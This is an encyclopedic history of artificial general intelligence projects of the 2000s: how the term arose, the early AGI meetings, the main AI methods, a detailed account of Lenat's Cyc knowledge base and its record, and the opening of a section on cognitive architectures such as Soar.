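# Artificial general intelligence projects of the 2000s: their methods, goals and prospects

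## What "artificial general intelligence" meant in the mid-2000s

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones its makers did not anticipate. The term was new in the mid-2000s, though the goal was as old as the field of artificial intelligence. Almost everyone in the field then worked on narrow AI, systems built for one task or domain, such as chess or medical diagnosis. The few projects that aimed at general intelligence, or that observers thought did, had little in common. Cyc, a company project in Texas, employed people to write common sense down as logical statements. Blue Brain, in Lausanne, simulated brain tissue cell by cell. Novamente combined many algorithms in one program, and AIXI was a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run.

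### How AI turned narrow

The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 grant application by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* reproduces the text, in which they proposed that ten men spend two months on the conjecture that people can in principle describe any feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs, went further in a speech published in 1958, which *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

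The General Problem Solver, which Simon wrote with Allen Newell, shows how far off that was. The program split a goal into subgoals, then split those again, until a simple rule of thumb (a heuristic) could solve each piece. It solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and sums such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that later gave the field its name, Pennachin and Goertzel object that these are hardly general problems and that the program learned nothing. They still think any mind would need something like the program's subgoal method for planning.

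Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s was another attempt at the whole problem, and it missed its goals too. In their *Introduction* to a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel say that failures like these made most researchers wary of very ambitious work. Wang's online history, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, updated into 2026), places the turn towards special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s.

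There was a good case for the turn to specialized programs, because their results were easier to test. Researchers can count a chess program's wins and compare a diagnostic program's answers with those of doctors, but a program meant to become a mind can seem promising for decades without a clear test of success. Wang and Goertzel quote the standard AI textbook of the period, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig welcomed the field's new habit of basing claims on theorems and experiments and showing relevance to real applications.

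The dissenters doubted that narrow results would ever combine into general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel argue that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a whole system, so parts built separately may not fit together. Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., argues in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) that the intelligence that solves the problem in a narrow system is mostly the programmer's. A programmer works out how a machine could play chess and writes that down. The resulting program can play superbly without bringing anyone closer to a machine that could have worked out how to play by itself. No working general system supported either argument, and Pennachin and Goertzel concede that none of the approaches in their book had been "terribly successful yet".

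By then the goal had become somewhat disreputable. Pennachin and Goertzel write that colleagues treated work on general intelligence like an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine. Goertzel told the journalist George Musser that in the 1990s people thought anyone who mentioned building a machine that could really think was "a nutcase". Pennachin and Goertzel reply that well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion, while nothing known to science rules out AGI, which is "merely an engineering problem", though a very hard one. This answers the charge that AGI is impossible, but not the more damaging charge that forty years of trying had produced so little.

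### Where the name came from

The usual account of the name's origin comes from Ben Goertzel, who led Novamente. In about 2002, according to his *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but preferred it to the alternatives.

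Voss remembers the same year and book, but he credits Goertzel, Legg and himself with coining the term together. Goertzel's account is perhaps safer to rely on, since he does not claim to have coined it himself.

Two rival terms, "strong AI" and "human-level AI", were already in use. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI", but this implied that all other AI was "weak", an odd word for Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the separate thesis that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "Human-level AI", meaning a machine that matches people across the range of mental tasks, was the more respectable phrase. Goertzel (2007) disliked it because it set the target too low and because nobody could say what "human level" would mean for a mind very different from a human one. "General intelligence" had a history in psychology,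 where the "g factor" is the common ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

None of these people knew that the phrase was already in print. In 1997 Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had prepared a paper on war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, for a nanotechnology conference. It warned that self-replicating factories and "artificial general intelligence" could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to stop. The full paper defines advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples include running a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. Such a system need not resemble a brain or be conscious.

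Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper some years after the book, so the term seems to have been coined twice independently, and only the second coinage spread. Recent histories have begun to credit Gubrud. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), for example, lists his definition well ahead of Goertzel's. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), describes AGI as the banner of a group of researchers who persisted through the lean years of the 1990s. They did have that attitude in the 1990s, but they first encountered the term only around 2002. The book's publication date is also uncertain. Wang says that work on it began in 2001 and that it came out in 2006, while Goertzel gives 2005 and citations usually give 2007.

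### What "general" covered

Pennachin and Goertzel describe their target as software that solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Gubrud, interested only in what a machine could replace, had left all such inner life out. The more usable part of their chapter is a list of abilities. An AGI should

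- solve problems without restriction to a domain, in the sense in which a human can;
- probably be especially efficient in some particular domains;
- use its general and its specialised abilities together;
- learn from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers;
- get better at new kinds of problem as it meets more of them.

The second item is there because, on this account, human intelligence is not very general. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same task is set in a familiar social situation. Humans evolved special machinery for vision, language and dealing with other people, and they rely on slow methods such as mathematics for much else.

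AGI researchers meant different things by "general". It could mean handling whatever humans can handle. For AIXI it meant, roughly, solving every problem that a computer could solve in principle. For Wang's system, NARS, it meant being able to try any problem that the system could represent, with no promise of success. A project could make progress toward one of these goals without getting nearer to the others. Critics sometimes took "general" to mean able to solve every problem, but Wang says that no AGI researcher ever proposed this. He cites the wording that he and Goertzel published in 2007, which describes a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".

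There was also no agreed test for general intelligence. The best-known candidate was Alan Turing's, in which a program must pass for a human in a typed conversation. Pennachin and Goertzel regard passing as sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary. They argue that a machine without a body could hardly talk convincingly about having the flu, and that humans would likewise fail a test that required them to pass for a pocket calculator.

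In the mid-2000s, "artificial general intelligence" referred to the breadth of a system's abilities, which was considered separately from their level. A general system could therefore be fairly unintelligent, and a superhuman one, such as a pocket calculator, could be narrow. OpenAI now defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Musser finds that many people now use the word for superhuman intelligence. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president said that AGI had arrived or was arriving. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had specified a definition or a test. It was published by the AGI Society, which belongs to the community that took up the term two decades earlier.

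### The meetings of 2006 and 2008

That community first gathered in May 2006, at a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. Goertzel organised it with Bruce Klein, the president of his company, and Wang puts the attendance at around 40. Goertzel called it probably the first large-scale collision between academic AI researchers and "radical futurists". The academics and industry people included Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams, who led a project at IBM on simulating a mind. The futurists included Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the safety of advanced AI, and Hugo de Garis, who wanted to evolve artificial brains in hardware. One panel discussed how long the work would take. Goertzel found the gap between the camps strikingly small, since many of the academics were more interested in general and even superhuman AI than they cared to admit at work.

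Mainstream AI was also becoming slightly more open to the subject. Wang dates renewed calls for general-purpose systems, both inside and outside the established field, to roughly 2004 to 2007. In early 2007, Goertzel guessed that at least 50 of 2,000 people at an AI conference would now want to discuss the subject. He said such conferences had held no sessions on it five years earlier.

The first full conference, AGI-08, met at the University of Memphis in March 2008 and covered a wide range of approaches. John Laird spoke on extending Soar, a model of human problem-solving that dated from the 1980s, and Franklin's group presented LIDA, a newer model of the same broad kind. Sergey Pankov offered a way to approximate AIXI on a real computer. Goertzel's team described teaching virtual animals in the online world Second Life, and other sessions dealt with language, reasoning and brain modelling.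 A journal followed in 2009. The researchers set up their own outlets because, as Wang says, mainstream AI did not widely accept their view of intelligence as a single whole.

### The methods the projects drew on

Most of the technical ideas behind AGI were also used in narrow AI. The oldest is symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements or rules and reasons by manipulating them. For example, given the rule that every parent is older than their child and the fact that Ana is Ben's parent, a program can match the fact to the rule, fill in the names and conclude that Ana is older than Ben. It can do this without any understanding of what a parent is. A store of such statements is called a knowledge base, and the program that draws the conclusions is called an inference engine. The main attraction of symbolic AI is that a person can check every step. But somebody has to supply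 the statements, and plain logic is poorly suited to things that are only usually true.

Probability theory handles statements that are usually true. Suppose it rains on 20 days in 100, rain leaves the street wet nine times out of ten, and the street is wet for some other reason on one rainless day in ten. Then the street is wet on 18 days with rain and 8 without, so when the street is wet, the chance that it rained is 18 in 26, or about 69%.

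A complete table of probabilities for thirty yes-or-no facts needs 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, more than a billion. Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed, need far fewer because they record only which facts depend directly on which others. If no fact depends directly on more than three others, 240 numbers are enough. Pennachin and Goertzel note that such networks did well in many narrow domains, where the builder already had a fair idea of the dependencies, but that learning the dependencies from experience was very difficult. This is a serious defect for a general system, because nobody can specify its dependencies in advance.

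A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Training gradually adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the right ones. What the network learns is spread across the weights rather than written as statements, so it is hard to read. In the mid-2000s, few people were using such networks to pursue general intelligence directly. Stephen Grossberg's work had produced many specialised networks, each modelled on a particular region of the brain, and Pennachin and Goertzel thought that combining them might one day produce a brain-like AGI. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data and underlies today's leading systems, began its run of successes only in about 2012.

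Evolutionary search is modeled on breeding. The program generates a population of random candidates, scores each on the task, discards the worst, and makes a new generation by altering and recombining the best. The method needs a way to score candidates but no insight into the problem, and it uses a lot of computing time because most candidates are useless. John Holland's classifier systems, which evolve sets of if-then rules, typically had severe performance problems. Eric Baum's later variation seemed to have overcome some of them on a puzzle with disks and three pegs. This puzzle was easier than the Towers of Hanoi because any disk could sit on any other, so the number of moves grew only in proportion to the number of disks, whereas in the Towers of Hanoi it roughly doubles with each added disk. Pennachin and Goertzel could reproduce Baum's results only up to five disks.

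Several projects mixed these methods. De Garis used evolution to design neural circuits, and Novamente took the integrative approach, combining several AI methods around one shared store of knowledge to build general intelligence.

### Who used the label

The founders of Novamente, NARS and Adaptive A.I., Voss's company, called their work AGI and helped choose or spread the term. All three projects appear in the Goertzel and Pennachin book, which also includes Marcus Hutter's chapter on AIXI.

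Outsiders applied the label to other projects. Numenta, a California company, aimed to copy the working principles of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Blue Brain aimed to reproduce brain tissue for neuroscience, and observers counted it because a good enough copy of a brain might think. Neither appears in the title of any talk at AGI-08.

People inside the AGI community disagreed about whether Cyc was an AGI project. Wang includes it in his list of representative AGI projects, which had to be "clearly oriented to AGI", among other conditions. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that it had drifted away from that aim soon after it started in the mid-1980s and had no systematic programme for building an autonomous, creative intelligence, although they had heard of a new effort inside the company to push it back in that direction. Cyc's own staff believed that the largest single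 task in reaching AGI was to write down all of human common sense in logical form, and that they were already doing it.

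## Cyc: writing common sense down by hand

Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, came to that belief through two programs he had written earlier. Each made discoveries for a while and then stopped, and his explanation of why they stopped became the argument for writing common sense down.

### AM and Eurisko

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project of 1976. According to *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Lenat's work, it started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics. Each concept was a record with up to 25 slots for details such as its definition, examples and generalisations. The program kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and scored each task by adding up the reasons for doing it. It then applied whatever heuristics fitted the highest-scoring task. One heuristic was, roughly, to loosen a concept slightly if it had very few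 examples, because the looser version may be more interesting. In this way AM reached the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

It is hard to say how much of this the program did alone. Lenat watched the runs and supplied names such as "prime numbers" when he recognised a concept. He never published the code, and in 1984 Ritchie and Hanna complained that his descriptions were inconsistent and too vague for anyone to rebuild the program.

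Lenat thought the important lesson was how AM stopped making discoveries. He estimated that each interesting discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and that each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. If both figures are right, the number of discoveries must roughly equal the number of heuristics, so a program with a few hundred heuristics should make a few hundred discoveries. AM could not write new heuristics, so once it had used up the ones it had, it went back to elementary arithmetic.

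Lenat wrote Eurisko to remove that limit. It could alter its own heuristics as well as its concepts, and it used a new language in which a small change to a heuristic was likely to produce another sensible one. In Lisp, the language AM used, this was true of mathematical functions but not of heuristics. Eurisko's most famous success came in 1981 in a tournament of the game Traveller, in which players designed fleets of warships on a fixed budget. Most entrants built about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. Eurisko lost about 15 ships in a round of combat and its opponent about 5, so the opponent would run out first, and most opponents resigned within a round or two. Eurisko won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules.

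Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, because he deleted bad heuristics each morning and added better ones. The human runner-up in 1981 had also designed a similar fleet. Eurisko, too, eventually stopped finding new heuristics. It needed heuristics about heuristics to find them, and those stopped being useful after a dozen or so uses.

Lenat reasoned that people do not run out of ideas in this way because they can borrow from everything else they know. A doctor, for example, might borrow from warfare the idea of encircling an infection. A program that has information only about sets, or only about fleets, has no other knowledge to borrow from. This was a broad conclusion to draw from two programs that Lenat steered by hand and that nobody else could rerun. He had also blamed part of AM's trouble on its language, which has nothing to do with common sense.

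### The case for a hand-written start

Lenat drew a second argument from the expert systems of the early 1980s, which applied specialists' rules within one field. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the first published paper on the project, pointed out that these programs were brittle when they met problems their builders had not foreseen, and that supplying them with knowledge was laborious. If told that a rusty car has reddish spots, a diagnostic program might conclude that the car has measles. More medical rules would not prevent this, because the program lacks the non-medical fact that cars do not catch diseases.

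In *CYC*, a later article for a general computing audience, Lenat (1995) argues that a machine could not pick up such facts just by reading, because it would already need common sense to understand the text. He compares "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence". A reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell that "they" means the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Lenat thought machine learning faced the same problem, since "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows".

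Lenat proposed that people write the first million or so statements by hand, after which the program would know enough to start reading and learning for itself. He called this priming the pump, and in 1995 he thought the program was close to that point.

Cyc's premise, that a useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge of the world, was uncontroversial. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with it "wholeheartedly" and calls Lenat's way of encoding that knowledge a classic one that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised. The dispute was over whether a machine could get the most basic knowledge from ordinary text. Lenat thought it could not, because nobody writes that knowledge down. Encyclopedias do not mention that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut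 butter while half a table is not a table.

### Concepts, assertions and contexts

Cyc stores its knowledge in a logical language called CycL. Each concept has a name, such as Dog or Socrates, and assertions relate concepts to each other. An assertion can place an individual in a class (Socrates is a human) or one class inside a wider one (every dog is a mammal). Rules contain variables, as in "for any x, if x is a human, then x is mortal." Events also have names. To record that John gave Mary a book, staff create a term for that act of giving and then state separately who gave, who received and what was given. They can add the date or place later without redefining "give."

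The team began with a language in which each concept had a list of slots to fill. This handled "Austin is in Texas" well enough but was awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", for statements about what someone believes or wants, and for statements about other statements. By the late 1980s they had moved to a much more expressive logic.

Lenat's best small example of what all this is for is the pair "The pen is in the box" and "The box is in the pen". Most readers take the first pen for a writing instrument and the second for an enclosure, such as a playpen. A program whose dictionary links the word "pen" to both concepts can make the same choice with three more facts:

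1. A thing inside another thing is smaller than it.
2. A writing pen is smaller than a box.
3. A box is smaller than an enclosure for children or animals.

In "The box is in the pen," the pen must be an enclosure, because a thing is smaller than whatever contains it, and a box is larger than a writing pen but smaller than an enclosure. The same facts show that the pen in "The pen is in the box" is a writing pen, since an enclosure would not fit in the box.

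These facts about size all have exceptions, since a matchbox, for example, is shorter than most pens. Cyc therefore treats nearly every assertion as true by default, and staff can add exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions. At first they also gave each assertion a number for how certain it was. They stopped because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and any two of those numbers could end up being compared. Instead, Cyc collects the arguments for and against an answer and applies further rules to choose between them. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria, in this example, speak Basque. Cyc chooses the more specific argument and concludes that Fred probably speaks Basque.

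Some statements conflict because they assume different circumstances, not because one is an exception to the other. You can usually see people's noses, but in total darkness you cannot see anything. Cyc keeps such statements apart by placing each one in a context, which Cycorp, the company Lenat later formed to run the project, calls a microtheory. Each context has its own assumptions, for example that the light is good, that the year is 2023 or that the events take place in *Star Wars*. The system can name some Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in the real-world context. Contexts also save work because staff state shared assumptions once instead of repeating them in every assertion.

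Contexts also create extra work. When a rule in one context and a fact in another together support a conclusion, the system needs more rules to decide where that conclusion holds. Liu cites a 2010 study of ResearchCyc, the version for academics, which found that a trained specialist could take several minutes to choose the right context for a single piece of knowledge.

### How Cyc reasons

Lenat and Marcus work through an example in which Cyc deduces whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has six rules to use: people love their children; a daughter is a child of her parent; someone who sees an event knows who did what; a first step is a significant accomplishment; people are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant; and people smile when something makes them happy.

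The program starts by assuming that the person is not smiling, then combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. The girl is the person's daughter and therefore the person's child, so the person loves her. The person saw the event, so the person knows that she walked. Her walking was a significant accomplishment by someone the person loves, so the person is happy and therefore smiling. This contradicts the assumption, so the program rejects it. Cyc can print these steps as an explanation in stiff but readable English, along with the source of each rule.

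Cyc's logic is exact, but its rules are only usually true. If six independent rules each hold 95% of the time, all six hold about 74% of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. A hundred independent rules that each hold 99% of the time would all hold only about 37% of the time. Real chains should do better, since many steps are definitions or arithmetic. Still, Lenat and Marcus accept that long chains can go wrong, and suggest distrusting a conclusion that has almost no parallel in anything people have written.

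Speed was a harder problem, because a general theorem prover, a program that searches for any proof the logic allows, becomes hopelessly slow with millions of statements in so expressive a language. Most builders of symbolic systems respond by simplifying the language. Lenat kept the language expressive and gave up completeness, the guarantee that the system will find every conclusion that follows. Cyc keeps each assertion in its full logical form but also stores copies in forms that suit faster, specialised reasoners. One reasoner handles relations that chain together, such as location, and works out all the chains in advance, so Cyc can answer "Is Austin in the Milky Way?" with a single look-up. Others solve sets of linear equations or balance chemical equations. For each problem, Cyc runs the most efficient reasoner that applies, then repeats the process on whatever remains until it has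 an answer or runs out of time.

Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until Lenat's team noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. They switched it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Cyc's staff built its specialised reasoners one at a time. When Cyc was too slow on a new task, they showed its steps to human experts, asked how the experts avoided so much work, and programmed the shortcut. This gave Cyc a wide range of methods, but it is close to what Voss objected to in narrow AI, where the programmer supplies most of the intelligence. A child also learns shortcuts from other people, as Cyc's defenders could point out, but doesn't need a programmer to install each one.

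### Four decades of data entry

The project began at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, founded in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Liu recounts that the first plan was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles, one of each kind, and then 30,000 more by copying and editing the first 400. The team soon decided that it needed instead the knowledge an encyclopedia leaves out because every reader already has it. One early test was "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To understand this, a reader has to know about death and war, and why a general might mourn an enemy.

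Later, staff took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus give as one example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that the wet head belongs to the horse because horses have heads and barns do not. The person entering this fact would make it as general as possible (animals have heads) and then add related facts, such as that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life, and does not share it with another animal. Software helped staff find the right level of generality and flagged contradictions with older entries.

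A single general rule could replace millions of separate assertions. Stating that no mouse is a moose, and doing the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million assertions. Cyc's staff instead loaded the standard biological classification and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls inside the other.

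The number of assertions is therefore a poor measure of what a knowledge base contains, as Lenat pointed out in 1995, but it does show the scale of the work. The 1995 figures below are Lenat's, and Liu gathered the others from papers, talks and press reports.

| Year | Assertions | Total effort or cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 1 million | – |
| 1995 | about 1 million, after a move to a new language | 100 person-years |
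| 2001–2002 | 1.5 million | $60 million |
| 2015 | 15 million | – |
| 2021 | over 25 million | – |
| Final totals | about 30 million | 2,000 person-years, $200 million |

These figures allow a rough test of the pump theory. If a larger stock of knowledge made it much easier to add more, the work per assertion should have fallen sharply. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 1995 totals come to about 12 minutes per assertion and the final totals to about 8. Liu does find a late improvement that these averages obscure. A new assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. But a sevenfold saving over 30 years is not unusual as people get better at a job. Liu also suspects that the later material was easier, since a client's written business rules are simpler to formalise than unspoken common sense.

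Lenat also never settled how much knowledge would be enough. A 1991 press report gave his break-even point as about 10 million facts. The 1995 article describes a million axioms as the critical mass. In 2015, when Cyc had 15 million assertions, he said the pump was 95% primed. Because the threshold kept changing, no particular size of knowledge base could show that the theory was wrong.

Lenat formed Cycorp in 1995, when MCC was winding down. The company tried to bring in outsiders. In 2001 it released OpenCyc, a free version containing a small part of the knowledge base, and it later offered researchers the larger ResearchCyc. A 2005 online game asked players to judge whether statements were true. Many of Cycorp's papers from that decade describe quicker ways to put knowledge into the system, including statistical methods for extracting it from text, but far fewer describe getting anything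 out of it. In 2008 Cycorp offered OpenCyc as a backbone for the "semantic web", a plan to make web data readable by programs. Liu searched for applications built on it and found none. Cycorp took most of its technical documentation offline between 2014 and 2016, then ended OpenCyc in 2017 and ResearchCyc in about 2019.

The company supported itself through contracts. Liu estimates that about half of its money before 2010 came from US military and intelligence agencies. That work produced, among other things, a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks that analysts could query in English. In 2016 a new company, Lucid, set out to sell Cyc to businesses. Lenat told MIT Technology Review that most of the knowledge still to be added belonged to specialist fields such as finance or oncology (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016).

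### Answering doctors' questions

The fullest public account of Cyc doing useful work is about the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital and research centre. Its researchers often needed to find groups of patients for a study. One researcher wanted to know whether surgeons had ever implanted a certain aortic valve in reverse to replace a different valve, and how often infections had followed. To get an answer, researchers had to explain the question to a medically trained intermediary, who explained it to a database specialist, often with several rounds of clarification. This took about a month on average.

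*Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that lets researchers type questions directly in English. Cyc cannot reliably parse a long medical question, so it picks out the concepts it recognises and offers a list of short fragments, such as "pericardial valve model x was implanted". The researcher selects the ones that match their question. To join these into a single logical query, Cyc must then determine which blanks in the fragments refer to the same thing.

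Common sense helps Cyc complete the query. The patient and the surgeon in an operation are different people, and a valve is a physical object while an implantation is an event, so the valve and the implantation cannot fill the same blank. Cyc had distinguished objects from events since 1985. Staff only had to add that this type of valve is a medical implant and that valve replacement is a surgical procedure. The whole project enlarged the knowledge base by about 2%. Once the query is complete, the system plans a search of the hospital's databases, combines the results and displays answers as they arrive.

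The paper reports that new questions in heart surgery and related fields, which had usually taken one to ten weeks to answer, now took 5 to 50 minutes. The system was processing over 2,000 queries a week, compared with about 300 new ones a year before. The two figures are not comparable, because many of the 2,000 belonged to standing sets that the hospital reran on a schedule, such as the set of 275 that produced the statistics it owed to a surgeons' accreditation body.

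This is good evidence that Cyc could support a useful product in a demanding setting, but weaker evidence for Lenat's theory. The researcher did part of the interpretation by choosing fragments, and removing two human intermediaries would have saved a lot of time with any software. Six of the paper's eight authors worked for Cycorp. In a 2019 talk that Liu cites, Lenat said that 95% of the assertions used to answer the clinic's queries had been in Cyc before the project began. That shows a lot of reuse, but a system can use an assertion without needing it. One could test the need by removing the general knowledge, keeping the medical part and counting how many queries then fail. Neither Lenat's talk, as Liu reports it, nor the account of how the system joins fragments includes such a test.

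Hospitals are still Cycorp's market. Lenat died in 2023. As of 2026, the company's website, under the heading *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI*, offers software that records billable care, handles insurers' refusals to pay, plans staffing and forecasts what care patients will need after discharge. Cycorp claims more than 200 hospitals as users and says the discharge forecasts are 90% accurate from six hours onward, but doesn't explain what counts as accurate. The site still presents Cyc as codified common sense, in contrast to "patterns and statistics". Its company history says $100 million was spent on Cyc in the first decade, which is hard to reconcile with the $60 million total Liu found for the years up to 2002.

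### Did Cyc fail?

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. It was meant to start reading and learning by itself once it had enough knowledge, and then to make discoveries of its own, but no published evidence shows that it did. It never produced results on public benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare systems, and hardly anyone outside Cycorp used it for research. In Liu's judgement, its known commercial uses relied on standard methods for combining and searching databases, like those Oracle and IBM sell, and nothing indicates that its common sense gave it an advantage.

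Some of this shows only that Cycorp was secretive. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to symbolic AI, wrote in 2015 that outsiders could hardly tell what Cyc had achieved, because nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. A year later Davis asked for a single task, chosen by Cycorp, on which Cyc clearly performed impressively. But secrecy does not explain well why no self-taught Cyc appeared. Cycorp was looking for customers, so it would have had a strong reason to publicize a program that had started to learn from books.

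Marcus nevertheless joined Lenat in 2023 to write the most substantial recent defence of Cyc. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, among them explaining its answers, revising its beliefs and keeping track of context. They argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lack most of these. Their examples include invented journal articles and a chatbot that said Romeo commits suicide, then could not say whether he dies in the play. Those examples come from the models of mid-2023, and their argument about auditing is more durable. Unlike a language model, Cyc can list every rule behind an answer and where each rule came from, which matters to a hospital or a court.

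The paper recommends combining Cyc with a language model rather than using Cyc alone. It acknowledges that Cyc's knowledge is often too thin, that Cyc is often too slow, and that ChatGPT handles English better. Cyc would check the model's claims and generate true statements for its training, while the model would draft new assertions for Cyc. An early trial of such drafting was only partly encouraging. Asked to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL, GPT-3 produced something that looked right at first glance but represented the date as touching the object. The paper describes how Cyc handles some of the 16 abilities but reports no test of how well it does so, and therefore does not answer Davis's request.

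Conceding that ChatGPT's English is better is awkward for Cyc, because Lenat had argued that a machine could not learn to read until people had supplied it with common sense by hand, and that statistics could not settle which meaning of "pen" was intended. Language models learn from text without that preparation, and they now handle such sentences easily. Enough of the knowledge that people leave unwritten seems to be reflected in what they do write. This removes the main reason for thinking that the hand-written knowledge had to come first, though it doesn't make Cyc's explanations worthless.

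*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) starts from Lenat and Marcus's list and accepts that language models are unreliable because they match patterns and do not reason. But it rejects Cyc as the system to pair with them, calling it complex and proprietary, and proposes a different method of automated common-sense reasoning. It also suggests that Cyc's closed system may be one reason why its ideas never spread through AI research.

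## Soar, ACT-R and LIDA: general models of human cognition

Soar, ACT-R and LIDA are cognitive architectures. Each is a fixed set of memories and processes that its builders propose as the common basis of all a mind's abilities. The architecture specifies which memories a mind has, how information moves between them and how the mind chooses its next step. These projects focused on how a mind uses knowledge, whereas Cyc's staff worked mainly on what it has to know. To prepare one of the three systems for a new task, a programmer adds knowledge without changing the architecture.

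### Newell's argument for one theory

The main argument for building such systems came from Allen Newell, who co-wrote the General Problem Solver. His *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972) commented on the papers at a symposium of experimental psychologists. Newell admired the experiments but thought psychologists could go on running them for decades without arriving at a theory of the mind. They would discover an effect and then try to explain it by settling an either-or question, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once.

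Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) describes one of Allen Newell's proposals, which was to write a single program that could perform every mental task. He pursued this idea in Soar, which he worked on until his death in 1992.

Newell reasoned that the parts of a mind never act alone. Someone adding 64 and 36 has to read the digits, keep the goal in mind, recall that 6 and 4 make 10, hold on to a partial result and write down the answer. A theorist who studies only memory can attribute any result that doesn't fit the theory to one of the other steps. In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004), Anderson, Bothell and colleagues quote Newell's summary, "It is one mind that minds them all", and compare psychology unfavourably with medicine. They point out that a shoulder specialist has a fair idea of how the shoulder relates to the hand, because the whole body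 is visible, while a psychologist who studies decisions may have little idea how they relate to movement.

A cognitive architecture must use the same program to do sums, memorise lists and fly aircraft, so its builders can't invent a new kind of memory whenever an experiment goes badly. This requirement appealed to AI researchers because a program that met it would also be general-purpose, though somebody would still have to supply the knowledge for each task.

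### One decision in Soar

John Laird developed Soar with Newell and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s and still leads work on it. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes its basic cycle. Soar stores skills as if-then rules, and a rule fires when its conditions match the contents of working memory, which holds the current situation and goals. All the matching rules fire together, whereas many rule-based programs treat each rule as a possible action and pick one. Each rule that fires in Soar contributes information for choosing among possible actions, which Laird calls operators.

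Take a robot that has to reach a distant room, an example adapted from Laird's. One cycle runs as follows:

1. Data from the robot's sensors enter working memory.
2. Rules fire until no new ones match. Some propose operators, such as leaving by the north door or by the east door. Others state preferences, for example that one door is better or that the robot should reject the other.
3. A fixed procedure compares the preferences and selects one operator.
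4. The rules that carry out this operator fire and produce a command for the motors.
5. The command goes to the motors, and the cycle starts again.

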